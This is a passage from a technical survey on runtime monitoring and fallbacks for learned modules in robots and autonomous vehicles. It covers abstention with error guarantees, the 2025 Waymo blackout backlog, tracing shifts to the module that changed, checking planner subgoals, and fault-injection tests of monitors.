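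The third test did include detection. Sinha and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 images of a runway on clear mornings, then simulated taxiing in conditions that could include rain, snow and darkness. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. In a demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

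The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 new ones. The rate of missed faults stayed below the limit at every setting they tried. The false-alarm rate was near zero for a risk tolerance as low as 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The test runs came from the same mixture of weather as the calibration runs, so the guarantee applied. The method cannot resume normal operation after an alarm.

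### Fallbacks that fail for the same reason

The proof assumes that the fallback measurement is always accurate. In the taxiing test, the fallback was the aircraft's speed, which the simulated sensors always reported correctly. In a real system, the fallback can fail together with the module it replaces if both depend on the same thing. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

A fallback can fail if it reads the same corrupted message that triggered the alarm. For example, an aircraft might respond to an alarm by steering back to the centre line and parking there. If it steers by TaxiNet's position estimate and that estimate is 2 m wrong, it parks 2 m off the line. Switching to a second network that uses the same camera has a similar weakness, because mud on the lens affects both networks. Braking in a straight line avoids both problems because it uses neither the camera nor the position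 estimate.

Like the redundant sensors in the previous section, perception and the fallback are far more likely to fail together if a common cause affects both than if their failures are independent. Engineers therefore need to know how often the fallback works when perception has already failed, which they can't learn from tests in good weather.

### Withholding a decision

Abstention suits systems whose decisions can wait. For example, a company might use a language model to choose which department should handle a customer's message, and another program to forward it. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies how to withhold enough of these choices to keep the error rate of the rest below a target.

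Their system gives each decision a risk score $r(x)$ and answers only if the score is at most a threshold $\tau$. The quantity to control is the error rate among the answered inputs,

$$R(\tau) = \Pr[\hat y(x) \ne y \mid r(x) \le \tau],$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the model's choice and $y$ the correct one. The risk score combines several signs of doubt, such as a small gap between the two most likely options. For the smaller model, it also includes whether the answer changes when the options appear in a different order.

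Saeed and colleagues split the calibration data in half to certify a threshold. They use the first half to fit the risk score and propose thresholds, and the second half to test the thresholds from strictest to loosest. A threshold passes if the data show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below the target. Testing ends at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the system withholds everything.

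The error rate on answered inputs is then below the target with probability at least 90%, provided that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts the system has never seen, so for those shifts they only measured how often the system missed the target.

The experiments used two versions of the Qwen3 language model, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each model was trained three times and tested after each run on nine kinds of shifted data, for 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for a 10% target.

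| Rule | Small model: withheld | Small model: error rate | Small model: tests over target | Larger model: withheld | Larger model: error rate | Larger model: tests over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-JEV | 66.7% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 39.9% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 56.6% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 44.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 46.4% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 26.2% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
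| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold | 67.2% | 5.8% | 3 of 27 | 47.3% | 3.8% | 2 of 27 |

The method in the second row scores each input only by the probability of the model's top choice. The method in the last row has two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on data with a known shift, and applies the stricter one to every input. It exceeded the target least often, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

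At a 5% error target, the system withheld its answer on every shifted input with the small model and on 98.6% with the larger one. It stayed within the target only because it answered almost nothing. The calibration sets were too small to certify a 5% error rate with 90% confidence, which requires 45 answers without an error, compared with 22 for a 10% rate.

Abstention also often failed when it was most needed. When the correct option was removed from the list, leaving only wrong answers, the system still answered about 60% of the time with both models.

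Saeed and colleagues also tested switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm about the whole stream of inputs. On a set of exam questions that the models often answered wrongly with high confidence, the share of streams over the target fell from 98% to 44% with the small model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. In another case, the stricter threshold withheld more answers without making the remaining answers more accurate, and the share of streams over the target rose from 20% to 38%.

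### When a whole fleet becomes cautious

Saeed and colleagues count the withheld decisions but not the work of the people who would have to make them. Referring decisions to people can become hazardous if many requests arrive at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city.

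According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over.

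Waymo's account gives no sign of a detector error. The lights were out, the cars had a rule for that, and each request was a reasonable precaution that had worked in smaller outages. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director said at a hearing that the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals had together caused the difficulty.

A team that can handle routine requests for help can still fall behind when many cars ask at once. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each ask for help about once an hour at unrelated times, which produces about 17 requests a minute. If one event makes them all ask within five minutes, the rate rises to 200 a minute. A team that can answer 140 a minute would then have 300 cars waiting after five minutes, and the last car would wait about two more minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports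 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

Waiting cars can cause further delays. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which operators released them mattered. This may be hard to manage with a remote service that treats each car separately.

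Besides causing traffic jams, the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to the local transportation authority, SFCTA, which also says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars also blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's line for emergency services, according to KQED. Both sources mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stops of two minutes or more, so it could include the same car several times.

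The outage could also have been a common cause of the requests for remote help and the delays in answering them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted both traffic lights and mobile phone networks, and remote help depends on a connection. Waymo, however, attributed the delays to the number of requests.

Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces requests but also removes some human checks, and it helps only with power cuts. In November 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported another pause, after several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

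A response that depends on a person needs a fallback in case that person does not answer in time. For example, a car that gets no answer within 20 seconds could pull over if it can do so safely. Engineers also need to plan for the number of alarms one event could cause across the fleet, which cannot be estimated from the average rate on a normal day.

### Finding the module that changed

Once the system is safe, engineers have to find out what caused the alarm before they restart it. The cause may lie in any module upstream of the interface or outside the system. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping which quantities in a system determine which others, then searching the map in three stages. Engineers first identify the subsystem responsible, then the component inside it, and finally check whether a natural change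 in the environment explains the shift.

In such a map, every quantity $X_j$ depends on its direct causes $C_j$ through a *mechanism* $P(X_j \mid C_j)$. If the messages from TaxiNet have shifted, either the images have changed while the network responds as before, or the network now responds differently. One way to tell these cases apart is to combine old and new mechanisms and measure the result.

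Suppose the average OOD score of the messages rises from 2.0 to 5.1 in a week when both the weather and the network's version changed. Engineers run both versions on images from both weeks:

| | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| New network | 4.0 | 5.1 |

The new images add 0.5 with the old network and 1.1 with the new one, an average of 0.8. The new network adds 2.0 with the old images and 2.6 with the new ones, an average of 2.3. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 3.1, most of which comes from the network. These averages are *Shapley values*, which divide a total among several causes by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which the causes could have occurred.

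If the images account for most of the change, the cause could still be a dirty lens or an early sunset. Leest and colleagues propose looking first for faults in the equipment and data processing, then checking whether known outside factors, such as the time of day, explain the rest. Sometimes engineers won't be able to identify the real cause because it is missing from the map. The proposal includes no experiments, and its example is a system that predicts which customers will leave a company. The method also requires engineers to trace each output back through every step that produced it, which many current tools can't do.

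The right repair depends on what caused the shift. Engineers can reverse a bad update or clean a lens, but a lasting change in the environment may require retraining. SHIFT-JEV keeps a retrained model only if it does significantly better on new data and loses at most 5 percentage points of accuracy on old data. With the small language model, this rule accepted every update after a real shift and rejected every update when nothing had changed. With the larger model, it also rejected one update in all three training runs, because 80 test items were too few to confirm a gain of 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

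## Checking plans before another module carries them out

Most of the messages discussed so far have been estimates, such as a position. Many robots and software agents also pass goals between modules. A *planner* breaks a long task into *subgoals* and sends them to a *policy*, the module that chooses the actions to reach each one. A subgoal can be useless for the task or impossible for this particular policy to reach, but it can't be inaccurate in the way an estimate can.

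A subgoal can be text, an image, a set of numbers or a feature vector. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, use text. Their planner receives a task, such as putting all the blocks in a vertical line, and outputs an instruction for the policy, such as moving the green circle near the green star. They trained the two modules separately. During training, the policy received instructions written by people, but in operation it receives the planner's.

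### Sensible subgoals that a policy never learned to reach

Engineers often train a goal-conditioned policy on recorded runs. They take a state from a run, choose a state a few steps later in the same run as the goal, and train the policy to reproduce the actions in between. Every training goal is therefore a state that the robot reached soon after the starting state.

Suppose engineers train a steering policy for the taxiing aircraft in this way, with goals up to 20 m ahead. A planner then sends the end of the taxiway, 300 m away, as a subgoal. The destination is correct and reachable, but the policy was never trained on such a distant goal and may steer badly.

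*Topological Necessities* (Shi and Li, 2026) describes this problem for simulated robots in mazes. Its planner finds *gates*, narrow places that every successful route must cross. In two tests, sending distant gates directly to the policy lowered the success rate by 12.7 and 3.3 percentage points. Dividing the long stretches between gates at additional narrow places gave better results. On one task with a humanoid robot, this raised the success rate from 70% to 96% and reduced stalls by 64%.

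A nearby subgoal can also be unfamiliar. A robot's state includes its speed and posture as well as its position, and in the recordings the robot is nearly always moving. If the planner sets a subgoal in which the robot is standing still at the final position, the policy treats the subgoal as already reached, and the robot stalls before it gets there. Each number in this subgoal is within its usual range, so a range check would accept it.

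### A bound on the policy's error

Shi and Li prove a limit on how much unfamiliar subgoals can harm a policy. Let $s$ be the current state, $w$ a subgoal, and $\delta(s,w)$ the expected distance between $w$ and the state that the policy reaches when it aims for $w$. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of the planner's subgoals in state $s$. Let $\mu_{\text{path}}$ be the distribution of the training subgoals for that state that lie a short way ahead on the planned path. Then

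$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu}[\delta(s,w)] \;\le\; \varepsilon_\pi + L_\delta\, W_1(\nu,\mu_{\text{path}}).$$

$\varepsilon_\pi$ bounds the policy's average error on familiar subgoals, and $L_\delta$ bounds how fast the error grows as a subgoal moves. $W_1$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the subgoals in one distribution must move to produce the other.

The theorem has three assumptions:

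- **Consistency:** the policy's average error on training subgoals along the path is at most $\varepsilon_\pi$ in every state, not only on average over all states.
- **Smoothness:** moving a subgoal by a distance $r$ changes the policy's error by at most $L_\delta r$.
- **Coverage:** the recordings contain suitable subgoals ahead of every state on the path. In their experiments, Shi and Li required at least four.

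The proof pairs the planner's subgoals with training subgoals so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This minimum average is $W_1$. The policy's average error on the training subgoals is at most $\varepsilon_\pi$, and replacing each training subgoal with its partner adds at most $L_\delta$ times the distance between them to the error.

Suppose a policy misses familiar subgoals by 0.2 m on average and $L_\delta$ is 0.5. If the planner's subgoals are on average 1 m from their training partners, the expected error is at most 0.7 m. If they are 10 m away, the limit is 5.2 m.

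Smoothness is the hardest assumption to justify. It must also hold for the planner's subgoals, and Shi and Li acknowledge that the error can be arbitrarily large outside the training data. Engineers can estimate $L_\delta$ from familiar subgoals, but the true value may be much higher for unfamiliar ones. Engineers therefore most need the bound when the distance is large, but it is also least reliable then.

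A further result concerns whole runs. If errors accumulate in proportion to the number of steps, the success rate that the theorem guarantees falls in proportion to $W_1$. Shi and Li compare this with the success rates of four rules for choosing subgoals:

| Subgoal sent to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A recorded state near the path, moving in the right direction | 90% |
| The same, but with its position replaced by a point on the path | 77% |
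| The robot's current posture, placed at a point on the path | 67% |
| Any recorded state near the path, moving in any direction | 62% |

The estimated distance from the training subgoals increases down the table, as the theorem would suggest. However, the estimates come from argument rather than measurement, and four rules would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24.

### What a check could measure

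A runtime check receives one subgoal at a time, whereas the bound compares two distributions. If the planner's distribution is reduced to a single subgoal, $W_1$ is that subgoal's average distance from the training subgoals. A program can therefore compute a distance score that uses the current state as context. It finds recorded states similar to the current one, collects the subgoals that the policy trained on from those states, and averages their distances from the new subgoal.

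The training subgoals are spread out, so even an ordinary subgoal has an average distance to them above zero. Engineers would therefore set the alarm level from held-out subgoals, not from the formula. For images and feature vectors, they also need features in which similar subgoals are close together.

This score can't detect a change in the policy's own error. If a robot's gripper wears out, for example, the policy may start to miss familiar subgoals while the score stays low. Engineers can detect this by comparing each subgoal with the state the robot reaches. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) calls the average difference the *reachability error*. Engineers can measure it only after the policy has acted, so it can help prevent failures on later subgoals but not on the current one.

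Shi and Li's system also monitors the robot between gates for drifting, stalling or inconsistent progress, and replans when it finds a problem. Monitoring each stretch between gates separately reduced false alarms from 3.2 to 0.92 per run on one maze task and from 1.46 to zero on the other, without lowering the recovery rate.

### True and generated subgoals

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) tested how much performance a system loses when its planner generates the subgoals. The experiments began with LeWorldModel, a network that turns images into feature vectors and predicts how actions will change those vectors. The original system plans by searching directly for actions that bring the predicted features close to those of a goal image.

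The researchers added a high-level planner that searches over *macro-actions*, each a list of 32 numbers that summarises up to 15 steps of movement. A second network predicts the features that each macro-action would lead to, and the first predicted feature vector becomes the subgoal for the original system. The original system, which is unchanged, serves here as the low-level module, although it searches for actions instead of using a trained policy.

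The main test was PushT, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Each goal was an image from 25, 50 or 75 steps later in a recorded demonstration. Each result averages three sets of 50 attempts, using the best settings found for each method.

| Method | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system without subgoals | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
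| Generated subgoals, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Generated subgoals, search near training data | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |

At 50 steps, the system succeeded 73.3% of the time when its subgoals were true future states from the demonstration. The low-level module could therefore carry out good subgoals, and most of the failures with generated ones came from the planner. However, the true subgoals came from a successful demonstration, so they were useful as well as reachable, and the gap between 73.3% and 38.7% doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone.

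Caselli and colleagues then examined the planner's predictions when it planned two subgoals in a row. With macro-actions from real demonstrations, the prediction error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. With macro-actions the planner chose, it was 0.347 for the first and 0.011 for the second. The planner had found macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal, but the error for the first subgoal, which it sent to the low-level module, was over four times as large as with demonstrated macro-actions.

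### Why search is worse than noise

Noise produces bad subgoals by chance, but a planner that searches for the highest score tends to select candidates whose scores are too high. When the goal was 50 steps away, Caselli and colleagues' planner compared 1,500 candidates in each of 40 rounds. With so many candidates, even rare errors in the prediction network can determine which one the planner chooses.

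Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 subgoals, each with a true value of 0.5. For 990 familiar subgoals, the learned score has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. For the other 10, which are unlike the training data, the standard deviation is 0.3. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the highest score will be about 0.66 among the familiar subgoals and about 0.96 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will choose an unfamiliar subgoal about 97% of the time, although only 1% of the candidates are unfamiliar.

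A learned check can fail in the same way. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of bad subgoals. If the planner tests 1,000 independent bad candidates against the check, at least one will almost certainly pass, and on average ten will. The 1% miss rate applies to bad subgoals drawn at random, but not to the subgoals that reach the policy after this search.

The effect is weaker if the check examines only the planner's final choice, because the planner then can't use it to compare candidates. Retrying after a rejection restores some of the effect. If every proposal is bad and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one passes within ten attempts. Engineers should therefore limit retries before the system switches to its fallback. They also need to calibrate the check on subgoals the planner chose while the check was in place, since those aren't exchangeable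 with subgoals from normal recordings. A final check offers less protection if it was trained on the same data as the planner's score, because both may overrate the same subgoals.

Another approach is to restrict the planner's search. Caselli and colleagues stored macro-actions from the training recordings and let the planner search only small variations of them, which produced the gains in the last row of the table. With a fixed sequence of two subgoals, planned once at the start, the same restriction raised the success rate at 50 steps from 42.0% to 64.0%, above the original system's 52.7%. At 25 steps, however, it lowered the fixed sequence's success rate from 90.7% to 70.7%, so a restriction that excludes misleading plans can also exclude good ones.

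The researchers also tried a planner that could choose only from a learned list of 128 macro-actions. In an exploratory comparison, this raised the success rate at 75 steps from 20% to 34% but made little difference at 50 steps. Their model was small, and they note that earlier researchers got much better results on PushT with a larger one, so these numbers don't apply to all planners.

### Penalising plans that the skills know little about

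Some planners choose a sequence of separately trained skills, such as picking up an object and then placing it. Each skill can have a *Q-function*, a network that estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from a given state with given settings. *STAP* (2022) describes a planner that predicts the state after each skill and looks for the sequence with the highest product of these estimates.

A Q-function can be wrong if an earlier skill leaves the objects in an arrangement that the next skill never trained on. *STAP* therefore proposes a version that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

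$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{h=1}^{H}\big(Q_h - \alpha F_h\big)\Big],$$

where $Q_h$ is the estimate for skill $h$, $F_h$ is its uncertainty, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The uncertainty can be the variance among an ensemble of Q-functions.

Suppose one plan has three skills, each with an estimate of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has three skills, each with an estimate of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.02. Without the penalty, the planner chooses the first plan, by 0.86 to 0.73. With $\alpha = 1$, it chooses the second, by 0.68 to 0.42.

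The uncertainty penalty is part of the planner's objective, so the planner may find plans whose uncertainty is underestimated, such as those on which all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a filter instead. At each round of planning, the planner discards the $n$ plans with the most uncertain Q-values. It measures uncertainty with SCOD, which can add an uncertainty estimate to an already trained network. Because the filter always removes the same number of plans, it can't detect when all of them are unfamiliar. An alarm would also need a fixed limit on the uncertainty of the plan that remains.

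Both methods require skills trained at least partly on states that are likely to occur in the task. Otherwise, the Q-functions will be uncertain, or confidently wrong, about most useful plans.

### Learning which subgoals are reachable

A planner can also learn from the start to propose reachable subgoals. In Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, the planner sends a sequence of images to a robot's policy. The researchers first trained a network on videos to estimate how quickly one scene can lead to another. Its score is

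$$R(s_i,s_j) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to get from scene $s_i$ to scene $s_j$, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The score is 1 if the robot is already there, about 0.60 if it needs ten steps, and 0 if it never arrives.

The score measures more than the time between two frames. In one recording, a robot grasped a nut, dropped it and grasped it again about 100 steps later. The network gave the second grasp a score of 0.80 from the first, because the two scenes were nearly the same. A score based only on elapsed time would have been 0.004.

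Gao and colleagues used this score to choose which frames of each training video should serve as subgoals, combining it with a measure of progress on the task and a preference for even spacing. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated robot-arm tasks, the system succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for evenly spaced subgoals. Its success rate fell to 78.0% without the reachability score and to 74.2% without the measure of progress, so subgoals need to advance the task as well as be reachable.

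A runtime check could apply the same score to each generated image and reject those that seem too hard to reach. The score would still be only a proxy for what the policy can reach, because the network learns from videos what the recorded robots could do. A policy less capable than those robots may be unable to reach some subgoals that score well.

Text subgoals need a different comparison. Wulff and colleagues trained a network that gives similar feature vectors to an instruction and to the image and movements that match it. They then used the similarity score to fine-tune the planner to prefer its highest-scoring outputs to its lowest-scoring ones, with results comparable to training on human-written instructions. Engineers could also compute the score before the robot moves and stop the robot if the planned movement doesn't match the instruction. This would not catch a bad instruction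 that the policy follows correctly. Training the planner to raise the score also makes the score less useful as an independent check on that planner.

### When the policy ignores the plan

Checking subgoals is pointless if they don't affect what the policy does. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner sends waypoints to a policy. Each waypoint specifies a target position for the robot's joints, the state of its gripper and the number of steps to take. The policy also receives the camera images and the instruction, so it may be able to choose its actions without the waypoint.

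In one test, each target was replaced with the robot's current position while everything else stayed the same. This changed the actions only 0.6% as much as changing the policy's random noise did, and the success rate on LIBERO-Long did not fall. Checking the targets would therefore have given almost no information about the robot's behaviour. The check might have approved a safe target while the policy moved the robot somewhere else.

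Xie and colleagues then fed the target into every layer of the policy and added noise to it during training, which discouraged the policy from relying on a shortcut. The success rate on LIBERO-Long rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now reduced it by 7.4 percentage points. Engineers can run the same erasure test before they design a check. They should measure its effect on success as well as on actions, because a policy can react strongly to its subgoals and still fail.

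### Disagreement about the current state

A planner and a policy can also fail because they interpret the same scene differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, using systems with two language-model agents, a planner that sets subgoals and an actor that carries them out. The tasks were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds.

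In one Sokoban example, the actor's estimate of a box's position was one column too far right. The actor pushed the box right twice, when it should have pushed right and then up, and the box got stuck. The subgoal was an ordinary one that the actor could have carried out, so there would have been no reason for an OOD score for subgoals to flag it.

Li and colleagues measured such disagreements by having both agents fill in the same form about the scene, with a fixed set of answers for each field. Neither agent could see the other's form. They counted a *state mismatch* if any field differed when the planner handed over to the actor. When the same model played both roles and saw screenshots, the forms differed at 26.5% of handoffs for Anthropic's Opus-5 and 41.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. With text descriptions instead of screenshots, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%. Much of the disagreement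 therefore came from reading images.

Some disagreement could be random, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. The researchers therefore repeatedly asked each agent about the same scenes. For all eight models they tested, the planner and actor disagreed with each other more often than each disagreed with itself. For Opus-5, the difference was 22.8 percentage points.

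An actor can also follow every subgoal even when its interpretation of the scene doesn't match the planner's. Of the runs in which the actor pursued every subgoal, 82.9% contained at least one mismatch. Li and colleagues also found a mismatch in 85% of failed runs, but this is weak evidence that mismatches cause failure. If each handoff had an independent 26.5% chance of a mismatch, 84% of runs with six handoffs would contain at least one, whether or not they failed.

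In one experiment, the actor received a subgoal that it could not carry out. GPT-5.6-sol returned control to the planner in only 0.4% of these cases, but in 94.5% when it also received relevant facts about the scene. Random facts in the same format did not help. An actor that misreads the scene therefore cannot reliably detect whether its subgoal is possible.

Li and colleagues also built a runtime check that compares the forms at each handoff. If they differ, the system pauses, shows both agents the disputed fields and lets them discuss their answers. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related model GPT-5.6-terra as actor, this raised the success rate on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%. The check needs no information about the true state, but like any comparison between modules, it can't detect an error that both make. The agents may also agree on the wrong answer. When this pair instead received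 true facts about the scene, mismatches fell from 61.9% to 7.3% and the success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Part of that gain probably came from each agent having better information, not only from their agreement.

The following table compares the different measures of a planner-to-policy interface:

| Measure | What it compares | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to training subgoals | The new subgoal and those the policy trained on from similar states | Before the policy acts |
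| Reachability error | The subgoal and the state the robot reached | After the policy acts |
| Loss from generated subgoals | Success with true subgoals and with generated ones | In tests with recorded solutions |
| Sensitivity to the plan | The policy's actions with the subgoal intact and erased | In tests, or before acting if the policy runs twice |
| State mismatch | Two modules' descriptions of the same scene | Before the policy acts |

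### Training both modules together

A check can reject a bad subgoal, but it doesn't make the planner any better at choosing the next one. Training the planner and the policy together can remove the mismatch itself. Grislain and colleagues do this with a method called ORCHID, for a planner that generates a sequence of images and a controller that moves a robot arm towards each of them. It repeats three steps:

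1. Train both modules on a set of successful runs. At the start, these are human demonstrations.
2. Let the system attempt many tasks, several times each, and keep the first successful run for each.
3. Add these runs to the training set and start again.

The planner learns to propose images of scenes that its controller has reached. The controller learns from runs in which it followed this planner's subgoals.

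Grislain and colleagues tested ORCHID on CALVIN, a simulated set of 34 tasks in which the robot has to follow up to five instructions in a row. The share of attempts in which it completed all five rose from 29.2% to 71.3% after three rounds. Some of this gain came from having more data. To isolate the effect of adapting the modules to each other, the researchers replaced the original training data with an equal amount of data from the first round and retrained each module separately:

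| Planner | Controller | Completed all five tasks | Reachability error, all subgoals | Reachability error, last subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 29.0% | 12.30 | 16.73 |
| Retrained | Original | 24.4% | 11.42 | 14.58 |
| Original | Retrained | 33.4% | 12.76 | 15.60 |
| Retrained | Retrained | 34.7% | 12.56 | 12.80 |

The errors are distances between images, measured in pixel values. Retraining only the planner made its subgoals easier to reach but lowered the success rate. Grislain and colleagues explain that an image doesn't show everything that matters. For example, the scene can look right while the robot holds an object at an angle that makes the next step fail. A monitor that used only the average reachability error would have ranked this combination best, although it completed the fewest tasks.

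Joint training also makes the modules less interchangeable. Given true subgoals from human demonstrations, the retrained controller succeeded on 87.6% of single tasks, compared with 90.0% for the original. It was better at following its own planner but slightly worse at following other subgoals. If engineers replace the planner, they may have to retrain the controller too. They would also have to refit any OOD score after each round of joint training, as after any other change to an upstream module.

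ORCHID needs many attempts at real tasks and a reliable way to recognise success. In a simulator, a failed attempt uses only computing time, but a physical robot may break something. Training also takes more computing as the training set grows. A version that trained only on the newest runs needed less computing, but it completed all five tasks 57.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the full method. ORCHID can start from a weak system, and on a simpler set of tasks it raised the success rate from 15.6% to 72.6% over ten rounds. But if the first system almost never succeeds, there are too few successful runs to learn from.

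Caselli and colleagues also trained their high-level planner together with the low-level module, but found no measurable gain. This is probably because they trained both to predict recorded runs, whereas ORCHID selects runs by whether the planner and controller succeeded together. Predicting recordings more accurately doesn't necessarily stop a planner from exploiting the errors that remain.

Shi and Li's results support keeping the modules separate. They found gates using recordings of a point moving through a maze, then used the same gates for a humanoid robot without retraining. The humanoid succeeded 96.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it followed a map without gates. When they replaced its policy with one of a different type, it still succeeded 95.1% of the time. The gates could be reused because the maze stayed the same and the system turned distant gates into nearby targets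 that each policy could follow.

A jointly trained system still needs checks, because if the lighting or the objects differ from those in training, the planner may again propose subgoals that the controller can't reach. Joint training also requires access to both modules. A company that buys a fixed policy can adapt only its planner, but in Grislain and colleagues' test, adapting only the planner lowered the success rate.

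## Testing whether the checks catch failures

Position estimates, object lists and subgoals need different checks, but engineers can test them all by deliberately causing failures and seeing whether an alarm comes early enough to help. The tests have to include the fallback, because a check can detect a fault without preventing the accident.

### Running every test twice

An alarm is false if the system would have done well without it. When a taxiing aircraft brakes after an alarm, nobody can see whether it would otherwise have left the runway. In a simulator, engineers can find out by running each test twice with the same starting position, wind and faults. In the first run, the program records alarms but doesn't act on them, which shows whether and when the aircraft fails and when each alarm came. In the second run, alarms trigger the fallback, which shows whether the fallback works.

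In tests on a real runway, a pilot would take over before a failure, so engineers can only estimate how the run would have ended. They can still use these tests to record false alarms, which are hard to estimate from simulated images.

### Making the system fail

The most direct test is to change the messages at an interface. The table gives examples for the taxiing aircraft, along with the check from earlier sections that should detect each one.

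| Injected fault | Real fault it imitates | Check that should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers freeze at 1 m and 10° | The upstream program hangs | Comparison of messages two seconds apart |
| Position is 2 m too high from the start | The camera is out of alignment | A sufficiently accurate second sensor |
| Position error grows by 0.1 m per message | The camera mount slips | A sufficiently accurate second sensor |
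| Heading has the wrong sign | Two teams use different conventions | Relation between position and heading |
| The two numbers change places | A software update reorders the message | Mahalanobis distance |
| Messages arrive a second late | The computer is overloaded | Timestamp check |

Before the test, engineers should fill in the last column with the check they expect to raise the alarm. If a different check raises it, the expected one may be broken, and the system may have caught the failure only by luck.

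Tests should also vary the size of each fault and when it begins. Suppose a position error starts to cause failures at 1.5 m, but the check detects only errors above 1.8 m. A test that used only 3 m errors would not reveal that errors between 1.5 and 1.8 m can cause failures without being detected.

Engineers invent the faults they inject, and these may be unrealistic, so the next step is to replay errors that the upstream module has actually made. In a closed loop, engineers can add each recorded error to the simulated aircraft's true position. Replaying the recorded messages wouldn't work, because they don't respond to the steering. For example, if the network once reported 1 m when the true position was 3 m, its error was −2 m, so the simulator sends 0.5 m when the simulated aircraft is at 2.5 m. The recorded errors should come from similar positions and lighting, since TaxiNet's errors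 depend on both. Engineers should also replay them in their original order, because one shadow can affect many images in a row.

The third kind of test replaces the upstream module with a retrained version and leaves the downstream module and the checks unchanged. Engineers then compare the change in the system's performance with whether the checks raise alarms. They should try at least one version with higher average accuracy, because it can still harm the system, as one did in Wu and colleagues' pedestrian detector. They can also make a worse version, for example by training it on half the data.

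Engineers should test the check on types of shift they didn't use to tune it. If they tune the alarm level on images with fog and noise, they should test it on snow, blur or a crossing runway. Splitting foggy images at random between tuning and testing would show only that the check works in fog. Engineers can hold out each type in turn and report the worst result as well as the average.

### Missed failures, false alarms, warning time and availability

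The *warning time* is the time from the alarm until safe recovery is no longer possible. If it is shorter than the time the fallback needs to take effect, the failure should count as missed. An average warning time can hide these cases, so engineers should report how often the warning time was too short.

Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 runs, and 100 of them fail when the aircraft ignores the alarms. The check raises an alarm in time in 70 of these, too late in 20 and never in 10. It also raises an alarm in 45 of the 900 successful runs. The check misses 30% of failures if late alarms count as misses, but only 10% if the test ignores when alarms are raised.

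In the second set of runs, the fallback works in 63 of the 70 cases with a timely alarm. In two of the 45 false alarms, the aircraft stops in the path of another vehicle and causes an accident. The system now fails 39 times: 10 without an alarm, 20 with a late alarm, 7 because the fallback did not work and 2 because the fallback caused an accident. The check and its fallback reduce failures by 61%, although the check detected 90% of them.

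Lost availability is the service that false alarms interrupt. Here, they interrupted 5% of the runs that would have gone well. If the interruptions differ in length, lost time is a better measure than the share of runs interrupted, because a two-second pause matters less than an hour on a closed runway.

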